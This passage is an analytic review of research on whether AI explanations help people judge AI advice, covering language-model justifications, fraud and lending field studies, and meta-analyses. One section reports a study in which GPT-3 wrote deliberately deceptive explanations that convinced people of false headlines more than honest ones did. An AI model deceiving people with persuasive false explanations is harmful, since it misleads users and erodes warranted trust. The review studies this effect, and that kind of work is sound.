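Without explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6, but agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise because it was already 78%. Readers rated the quality of the justification almost the same when Theta was right (5.52 out of 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). When Theta was right, explanations also reduced the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

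Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When a wrong answer came with sources but no explanation, people clicked a link in 28% of cases. If the links influenced only the people who opened them, then in about 36% of those cases they must have led someone to reject an answer that they would otherwise have accepted. That is plausible, since 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources disagreed with it.

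Adding an explanation undid most of this protection. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% with sources alone to 76.9% with sources and an explanation. People who had read a satisfying explanation may have seen less need to check it. They clicked on sources slightly less often, although this difference was not quite significant. The benefit of sources also depends on what they contain. In this experiment, the sources tended to contradict Theta when it was wrong. In an earlier experiment, physicians often accepted wrong advice because a cited source seemed to support it.

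Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's share at just under half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions were not introduced deliberately and occurred in only three questions, so the lower acceptance rate may be due to those questions being easier.

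### Longer explanations and stated doubt

People can also misjudge an AI because its explanations are long. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 online participants in the United States estimated the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers from one of three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

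People who saw the models' usual explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the exam answers. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the selected questions correctly, and PaLM 2 answered 50%. The researchers had chosen questions to cover different levels of the models' confidence, so the selection was probably harder than a typical exam. Some of the overestimation may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about how well such models usually do.

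A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is not open to this objection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained much better information about likely mistakes than people could get from the explanations.

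A second experiment varied the length of the text and how much doubt it expressed. Long explanations had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest responses only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Longer text made people more confident, but did not help them recognise wrong answers. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the responses without reasons.

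The wording of a response strongly affected how likely people thought it was to be correct. Their estimates were lowest when it began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". The researchers had told the models which phrase to use, so the stated confidence did not necessarily match a model's own probability. When the researchers analysed only the responses in which it did match, people's estimates were closer to the true accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. This analysis selected from existing data, and no participant used a system that adjusted its wording to match its probability.

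Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The same thing happened in the experiments with confidence scores.

### Persuasive explanations of false claims

A language model can explain a false claim as readily as a true one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people in the United States rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About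 half the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true statement false or a false one true.

Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or deceptive verdicts without reasons did. They increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, nor did trusting AI less. The honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so these features probably do not account for the difference in their effects.

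The comparison with honest explanations needs some caution. People rated each statement before they saw the feedback, and someone who already had the right belief could move further towards a wrong one than towards the truth. The paper also mislabels at least one example. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and a text that describes the box as bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that text learned something true. A few such errors among the trivia statements would not affect the results for headlines.

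Danry and colleagues also found that explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support the conclusion. For example, the fact that a television channel supports a politician does not prove that the channel is about to expand. Readers can notice this kind of gap without looking anything up, but they cannot detect an invented fact that way, so a well-constructed argument with false premises would be harder to resist.

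Comparing several responses may help people judge explanations. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) found that when people saw each of a language model's responses alone, they trusted them about equally, whatever type of explanation came with them. Palod and colleagues report that this included unfaithful explanations. When people ranked several responses side by side, they trusted those with explanations more, especially those with justifications written after the answer, but false explanations lowered their trust. Chatbots normally give one answer at a time, and people were least sensitive to the quality of the explanation when they saw responses that way.

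### Fluent text and feature attribution as signs of accuracy

Feature scores come from a fixed calculation, and the results can look strange. The word "Posting" in a classifier of religious messages and red boxes over the background of a cat photograph gave people reason to doubt. A language model can instead write a plausible reason for almost any answer, so the text may look equally good whether the answer is right or wrong. The identical ratings in the experiment by Kim and colleagues are consistent with this, as is the chest X-ray experiment, in which doctors who received wrong advice did worse with text explanations than with saliency maps.

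The other results do not show that text explanations are generally the worse guide. The table lists how much different explanations changed acceptance, in percentage points, compared with showing the answer alone.

| Study | Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | Highlighted words | +14 | +14 |
| Kim and colleagues | Supporting facts | +11 | +5 |
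| Palod and colleagues | One-sided justification | +14 | +4 |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | +15 | 0 |

Highlighted words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, whereas text raised acceptance of right answers more. But these studies used different tasks, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted when they saw no explanation ranged from 54% to 78%. Lai and Tan's participants also had almost no idea which words indicate a fake review. The table therefore gives a reason to test both types of explanation on the same answers, but it isn't evidence that text is better.

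Text explanations do have one advantage for judging whether an answer is right, because they often contain claims about the subject that readers can check, whereas a highlighted word shows only what influenced the output. Anyone who divided 213 million by 430 million could see that Theta was wrong about Brazil, even though the explanation revealed nothing about how a language model works. Readers who noticed only that the explanation was detailed and well written had no way to detect the error.

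## Field experiments and studies of professionals at work

In studies of real decisions, professional users or working systems, explanations have usually changed people's ratings more clearly than their decisions. The main exception is lending, where explanations helped loan officers choose which recommendations to overrule. The most detailed studies date from 2016 to 2022, and few newer studies compare types of explanation.

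### Explaining a disappointing grade

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested explanations on 103 learners in an online course. Each learner had written an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other learners. Some people grade more harshly or less reliably than others, so a statistical algorithm adjusted the grades before combining them. The combined grade counted towards a course certificate.

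Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to one of three messages. The first gave only the final grade. The second added that the algorithm corrects for biased and inaccurate graders, and briefly explained how. The third also showed each grade the learner had received and how the algorithm had changed it. Learners then rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and how accurate the grading was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec measured trust as the average of these four ratings, from 0 to 6.

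| Message | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

People have little reason to study an explanation when they get the grade they expected, but they look for one when the grade disappoints them. A procedure that seems fair can then make the bad result easier to accept.

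Kizilcec offers two reasons why showing the individual grades undid this benefit. The grades may have confused learners, since those who saw them said they understood the system less well than those who saw only the procedure. They may also have drawn attention back to the result. For example, a learner who sees one generous grade among several low ones may start to dispute the low ones.

The explanation of the procedure was global (the same for everyone), and the individual grades added a local one. The experiment therefore can't show whether trust fell because people got more information or because they got a different kind. Confusion would also lower the trust score automatically, because perceived understanding was one of its four parts.

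These learners had written the essay and wanted the certificate, whereas a crowdworker would have to imagine a bad grade. But judging from the published statistics, only about 15 to 20 disappointed learners saw each message. Kizilcec also could not randomly assign disappointment, and learners who overrate their own work may respond differently to explanations than others do. Winikoff's 2026 experiment with simulated robots also found lower trust after full explanations than after shorter ones.

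### Feature attributions for fraud analysts

An online retailer used a random forest to score each order for its risk of fraud. The system approved orders with low scores, rejected those with high scores and sent the rest to analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of these analysts review past orders from the middle range. The analysts first saw only the order details, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with a feature attribution. The attribution came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

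In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and different orders. They also tested explanations that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
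|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Details, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

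Whether explanations helped in the first experiment depends on the baseline. They seem to have raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points compared with the score alone, but to have lowered it by 2.3 to 5.5 points compared with the order details alone. The first comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, while the second shows whether analysts do better with the whole system than without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations as if it were.

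The second experiment also used a different metric. In the first, the researchers measured the accuracy of decisions on orders they had selected so that half were fraudulent. In the second, 15% were fraudulent, the actual rate for orders that reach the analysts. Someone who approved every one of these orders would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated what each mistake costs the retailer. Approving a fraudulent order costs about three times its value. Blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may give up on the purchase or never come back. Approving a legitimate order brings in four times its value, including future purchases. This gives

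share of revenue lost = (3 × F + 0.8 × B) / (4 × L)

where F is the value of the fraudulent orders approved, B is the value of the legitimate orders blocked, and L is the value of all legitimate orders. Suppose there are 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent.

| | Approves everything | Catches 7 frauds but blocks 10 legitimate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% |
| Cost of missed fraud | $4,500 | $2,400 |
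| Cost of blocked orders | $0 | $800 |
| Share of revenue lost | 13.2% | 9.4% |

The careful analyst is less accurate but saves the retailer $1,300. In the experiment, accuracy and losses were likewise both highest with LIME, although neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

In the second experiment, the score made analysts more accurate and faster. They saved much of the time by passing fewer doubtful orders to a senior colleague, since the researchers counted each referral as a ten-minute delay. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision for 27% to 36% of orders with SHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower than those from the three methods,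 but made about equally good decisions with both kinds.

The new metric cannot explain why the two experiments disagree, because the results for accuracy changed as well. The difference in fraud rates cannot explain it by arithmetic alone either. If the analysts in the second experiment had caught fraud and blocked legitimate orders at the same rates in a half-fraudulent sample, they would have been more accurate with the score alone (69%) than with real explanations (64% to 65%). The analysts may have behaved differently when half the orders were fraudulent. Chance is also a plausible cause, since the first experiment had only 200 decisions with the score alone, and these were barely more accurate than random guesses.

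These experiments used real expertise and realistic costs, whereas crowdworkers do not know what a suspicious order looks like and their mistakes cost a retailer nothing. However, the experiments had only three participants, who were all the analysts available. Everyone also saw the conditions in the same sequence, so practice could account for some of the differences. The analysts reviewed past orders, and one found the experiment much less stressful than normal work.

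The analysts' comments suggest why the explanations did not help. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the order, and a record of how accurate such explanations had been. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster without them.

### Loan officers and their incentives

Explanations had better results in lending. Tian Lu described the field experiment behind *The Power of Disagreement* in an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Loan officers received recommendations from a highly accurate algorithm, and some also saw the main factors behind each one. Those who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. They noticed when the factors seemed to contradict each other. People working with the algorithm rejected fewer applicants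 who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who defaulted.

In another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that decisions improved when evaluators had both a large amount of information and explanations. This fits the idea that explanations help people who have something to check them against. The fraud analysts also had plenty of information, but they saw only the orders that were hardest for the model to classify, where its explanations may have been least useful.

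Studying real loans lets researchers observe consequences that they can't observe in invented cases, but it makes mistakes harder to count. A rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay, so researchers can't directly observe whether that person would have repaid. Lu's interview does not explain how the researchers identified wrongful rejections.

Incentives also affect whether people want an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonus depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations, though less so if the explanations were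 purely financial. Most experiments show participants the explanation without giving them a choice, so they cannot detect this avoidance.

### Who uses explanations inside organisations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the others described how their organisations used them. The main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models and wanted to find faults in them. Feature attribution was the most common type, and nobody reported a global explanation in regular use.

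At one company that served lenders, the system generated feature scores only after loan officers had decided whether to overrule the model, so the scores could not affect whether the officers relied on the model for that decision. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow and tended to pick out highly unusual drivers.

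Organisations often judged explanations by whether they matched experts' intuition. This check helped engineers notice that a program for detecting raised cheeks was using the mouth instead. It could also lead organisations to favour plausible explanations that misrepresent how a model works, such as the disguised rules for the bail model.

Interviews can reveal such practices, which no crowdworker experiment would. But they cannot measure whether explanations improved anything. Most of the organisations using explanations belonged to one network, the Partnership on AI, and the interviews predate chatbots that explain their answers to the public.

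In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists read explanations correctly. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems with data. They then planted such problems in census records, trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched 11 other data scientists explore the models. Five used SHAP plots, and six used charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so the charts show exactly how the model uses each input.

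For one of six planted problems, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the charts. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because of their popularity, which would not be a reason to trust a fictitious system.

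The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists online, showing them prepared results instead of having them explore the data. For about half, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

- People answered more questions correctly with the additive model's charts than with SHAP plots.
- Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in a local explanation meant, and 1.9% could do so for a global one.
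- The rearranged names made people less confident in the model, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use.
- About two-thirds of all participants thought it was ready.

The 11 observed sessions showed how people went wrong, but all the participants worked for one company. The survey had enough participants to compare groups, but it could not show what they would have found by exploring the data. It also could not separate the effects of the charts from the effects of the models, because the SHAP plots explained a different model. Nobody in either study was about to release a real product, so their mistakes had no real consequences. Later interviews by Xuan and colleagues in 2026 found that people without technical training also misread SHAP scores.

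### Whether laboratory results carry over

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Ratings do not reliably predict better decisions | Fraud analysts felt surer with explanations but decided no better |
| Empty explanations can raise ratings | Fraud analysts rated irrelevant explanations poorly |
| Explanations often increase acceptance of advice | Loan officers who saw the reasons disagreed about as often, but more selectively |

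The gap between how people rate explanations and how they act on them carries over best to professionals at work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that suggested changes to shift plans, each with a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". The nurses and shift planners generally liked the reasons, but did not accept significantly more suggestions or feel more confident because of them. The paper also cites a scheduler in actual use that covered 156 nurses and provided SHAP explanations. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied, but they may have explored the system more because they were already satisfied.

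It is less clear how much professionals rely on AI advice. In a randomised field experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*) found that arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on the experts' decisions. The experiment did not test explanations, but an explanation can hardly cause overreliance on a prediction that people mostly disregard.

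Professionals may also know things the AI does not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a lender's records and found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, knowledge that is hard to record as data. Most laboratory studies give the person and the AI the same facts, so they may underestimate how well professionals can spot bad advice.

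Field experiments can be large when the users are members of the public. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments with job recommendations that enrolled 18,947 and 30,973 job seekers and varied the information displayed. Specialists are harder to recruit, but a company could randomly assign each case in their normal workload to one type of explanation or to none. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls this an interleaved design. This design would have prevented practice from favouring the later conditions in the fraud experiments. But analysts might apply what they learned from one explanation to later cases without one, which would make the explanation's effect look smaller than it is.

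## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

Reviews that combine many experiments find that, on average, explanations add little to the accuracy of people's decisions, and that no type clearly outperforms the others. Explanations are also weakly associated with higher trust. These averages don't rule out large benefits in some tasks and harm in others.

### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Because experiments differ in their tasks and scales, researchers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the nutrition task of Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people who saw explanations made 74% of their decisions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer. The standard deviation was about 11.8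 points, so the standardised mean difference was 6 / 11.8, or about 0.5. The pooled effect is the average of these differences, weighted towards the more precise studies. Heterogeneity means that the true effect varies between studies. The statistic I² estimates the share of variation in results that is due to these real differences rather than chance. If I² is high, the pooled effect may describe few of the individual studies well.

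### Small gains in accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. The outcome was the share of correct decisions in classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a borrower will repay. Haag included only experiments that gave each participant one kind of help, so practice with one kind could not affect the results for another.

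People who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations (about 4,600 participants). They did better than people who had the advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice rather than the explanations.

In experiments of this kind, the standard deviation is often between 5 and 12 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations raises the share of correct decisions by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 64% for a gain of 0.52.

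Two earlier analyses produced similar estimates. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) used nine articles, and *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) used 14. The table gives the pooled effects of advice with explanations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Analysis | Articles | Compared with no help | Compared with advice alone |
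|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

As the number of articles tripled across the three analyses, the estimated benefit of explanations hardly changed, but the interval around the estimate narrowed until it just excluded zero. The analyses share some experiments, so they do not independently confirm one another.

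Schemmer and colleagues and Haag also differ on whether confidence scores are explanations. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, whereas Haag counted them as part of the advice. The difference affects how to interpret the review-classification experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which everyone with AI help saw confidence scores. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, every group with AI help received an explanation. By Haag's, the group that saw only advice and confidence scores did not, so highlighted words had to improve on confidence scores to count as a benefit.

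### What accuracy leaves out

The pooled gain does not show that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time in a task with two possible answers, and explanations raise acceptance of both its right and its wrong advice by 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy then rises by (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 1.5 = 0.9 points. If the standard deviation is ten points, this is a standardised difference of 0.09, the same as Haag's pooled effect. A slight general increase in reliance could therefore produce the whole gain, even if overreliance also rose.

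The analysis also did not measure trust, understanding or the time people spent on their decisions. It excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output, so it cannot show which type of explanation best teaches people how a model works. It also excluded experiments in which each participant saw several types of explanation, a design used in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues.

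### Risk of bias

Risk of bias is the danger that flaws in a study's design, conduct or reporting have distorted its result. Haag assessed it with a standard set of questions for randomised trials. The most common problem was missing information about how researchers had assigned people to groups and whether the groups were alike at the start. Some researchers had also excluded participants after assigning them, which can undo the benefit of random assignment if, for example, people who find an explanation confusing are more likely to fail an attention check and be excluded.

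Seventeen of the 33 studies had a low risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns, and four had a high risk. Compared with advice alone, explanations improved accuracy by 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. The effect differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the evidence for any average benefit is fragile.

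Flawed methods may have inflated the results of the studies at high risk of bias, but four studies are too few to rule out other causes, such as easier tasks or better explanations. The effect also may not rise steadily with the risk of bias across the three groups. In the 2024 analysis, the high-risk studies again had the largest effect (0.38), but the middle group's effect (−0.02) was below that of the low-risk studies (0.07). Haag (2026) reports a p-value of 0.02 for the middle group but an interval that includes zero, and these cannot both be right. The safest conclusion is that the better studies provide no clear evidence of a gain.

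Haag also looked for publication bias, which arises when researchers publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. When this happens, small published studies tend to show larger effects than big ones. Haag found no such pattern, but the test used cannot detect every form of selective publication.

### No clear winner among the types

Haag sorted the explanations into three types and compared each with advice alone. The next table sets the results beside those from 2024.

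| Type | 14 articles (2024) | 27 articles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Examples | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual explanations | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

In the 2026 analysis, only feature attribution had a significant effect. The three types did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so this result does not show that feature attribution is the best type. Their intervals overlap widely, and those for examples and counterfactuals are more than twice as wide as the one for feature attribution. The interval for counterfactuals runs from a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation to a gain of a fifth. The ranking also reversed between the 2024 and 2026 analyses, with feature attribution moving from last place to first.

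Haag's categories are also broad. Haag grouped global feature importance with local feature attributions, so the analysis cannot show whether explaining the whole model works better than explaining one output. Haag also counted anchor rules, which state conditions that are enough to produce an output, as counterfactuals. In one experiment with such rules, from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Its result, −0.55, was the most negative in the 2022 meta-analysis. The low figure for counterfactuals may therefore partly reflect results for rules.

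Haag's meta-analysis had no separate category for natural-language explanations or for rules that describe the whole model. From the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Haag included only the program-generated highlights and left out explanations written by people. The search terms covered feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, but not language models. The finding that explanation type makes no detectable difference therefore does not extend to explanations that chatbots write.

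### Explainability and self-reported trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combines 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and reports a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. At that level, differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). The abstract describes the correlation as "moderate", but the paper's own scale classes values between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak.

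Heterogeneity was high (I² = 78%). The published estimate of this variation implies that the true correlation between explainability and trust ranges from about 0 to 0.4 in most settings, so the two may be almost unrelated in some of them.

Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust would not measure the effect of giving people an explanation. If every doctor in a hospital used the same tool with the same explanations, those who like new technology might rate it as both easier to understand and more trustworthy than their colleagues do. Explainability and trust would then be correlated, even though every doctor had received explanations. Doctors who already trust a tool may also judge its explanations more kindly. Only an experiment that randomly gives some doctors an explanation and others none can rule out both possibilities.

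Atf and Lewis do not separate such experiments from surveys in their results or give a correlation for each type of explanation, although the studies included dashboards, written accounts and charts. Some details of the paper conflict. The selection rules excluded qualitative studies without statistics, but the paper later describes 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through interviews, observation and similar methods. It also gives two different test statistics for the same correlation, 17.1 and 7.7. The estimate suggests a weak positive association, but its exact size is uncertain.

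### Results by type and outcome

The survey of 97 papers by Rong and colleagues covers more outcomes than the meta-analyses. The following table counts its results by type. Each cell shows how many papers found a benefit from explanations compared with no explanation, how many found mixed results or no significant effect, and how many found harm, in that order.

| Type | Self-reported or observed trust | Perceived understanding | Tested understanding | Decisions with AI |
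|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution or importance | 3 / 5 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 2 / 0 |
| Examples | 4 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Rules or decision trees | 2 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 | – |
| Simple model shown directly | – | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 | – |

A paper that tested several types counts once for each, and a paper with different results on different tasks can count twice in the same cell. The counts exclude explanations that fit none of the types, and are approximate because some of the survey's entries group several papers or techniques. Natural-language explanations appear only once as a distinct type, in a chess study where text with expert knowledge improved people's play.

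Examples had the best results for trust and perceived understanding, with eight benefits and no failures. Only one result covered their effect on tested understanding, and it showed no benefit. Feature attributions also did better on perceived understanding than on tests. Simple models that people could inspect directly improved test results in three papers but did not make people feel that they understood more. A design team would therefore probably choose examples if it relied on ratings, but might choose a simpler model if it relied on tests.

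Counting significant results is seriously flawed, however, because it gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 1,000 and treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that there was none. If explanations improve accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, an experiment with 100 people in each group has only about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. It would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance. Many of the studies with results in the middle position could therefore have been too small to detect small benefits or harms.

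A newer review, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows which types of explanation have been studied less. It covers 107 experiments published up to 2025 and records what each one tested and measured, but does not count how often explanations helped. Seventy-four experiments included explanations of why the AI gave an output, a broad group that contains both feature attributions and reasons in ordinary language. Only 23 included examples, 16 global explanations and 14 counterfactuals.

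Fifty-one of the experiments measured trust, 37 measured acceptance of advice and 35 measured task performance. Only seven measured whether people recognised the AI's errors, the outcome that matters most for overreliance. Six tested combinations of explanations. Many of the experiments used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, which let the researchers control how often the advice was wrong but made the explanations less realistic.

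Reinhard and colleagues describe the findings on performance as contradictory. Some researchers found that explanations helped people understand the AI and rely on it appropriately, while others found that they overloaded people with information or reinforced what they already believed. Explanations increased acceptance in most experiments that measured it, and they increased trust in many studies. When the AI's accuracy was low or medium, however, explanations did not raise trust and sometimes lowered it.

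### Why a small average can include large effects

An average near zero does not mean that explanations do nothing in every task. Suppose they improve accuracy by 0.55 in 20% of tasks, reduce it by 0.2 in 10%, and make no difference in the rest. The average is

0.2 × 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.09

A study of a task from the first group could correctly report a large benefit, and Haag's pooled effect would also be correct, but neither result would apply to every task.

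The meta-analyses provide some evidence that the effect of explanations varies between studies. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study is likely to lie. For explanations compared with AI advice alone, the interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of ten points, explanations in a new study could lower accuracy by about six points or raise it by about seven. The interval is wide partly because the analysis had only 11 comparisons, several of them from very small groups.

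In the 2026 analysis, I² was 50% for the comparison with advice alone. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons, I² fell to 15% and the pooled effect stayed at about 0.1, so most of the measured variation came from a few experiments. Those experiments were not necessarily wrong, and they may come from the tasks where explanations matter most. Removing the most extreme results also always makes the rest look more alike. For the comparison with no help, I² was still 84% after Haag removed three outliers. The gain from AI advice seems to vary widely between tasks, as one would expect when the AI is far better than people at some tasks and no better at others.

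Chance also produces large effects. In the experiment with 100 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.09, any significant benefit will look at least three times too large. A large effect is more convincing when another team replicates it in the same task, but few researchers have tried.

### Cognitive fit

Haag suggests that cognitive fit theory may account for the mixed results. Iris Vessey proposed the theory in 1991 to explain why people sometimes work better with graphs and sometimes with tables. It holds that people solve a problem best when the information comes in a form that suits the task. Otherwise, they have to convert it in their heads, which takes effort and causes mistakes.

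The theory would explain why no type of explanation is best overall. If Mr Bender asks how to lower his heart-disease rating, his doctor can read the answer directly from a counterfactual. If the doctor wants to know which findings produced the rating, feature scores are easier to use, because with a counterfactual she has to work out how much each finding mattered. An average over both tasks could show no difference between the two types, even though each was clearly better for one task.

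Some experiments fit this account. Haag cites a 2023 study of medical images by Lukas-Valentin Herm, in which explanations of why the AI gave an output were associated with less mental effort and better performance than explanations of the whole model or counterfactuals. Counterfactuals seem more useful when people have time to explore and learn. The ChestAId experiment also fits, since marked regions had an advantage for finding a small rib fracture.

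Once researchers know a result, they can usually find a reason why an explanation did or did not suit the task. Haag did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task, so the meta-analysis shows only that type alone fails to explain the differences. A proper test would have independent raters judge the fit of each explanation before seeing the results, and check whether higher ratings went with larger gains. A single experiment could also give people two tasks and two types of explanation, with each type suited to a different task. If fit matters, the better type should change with the task.

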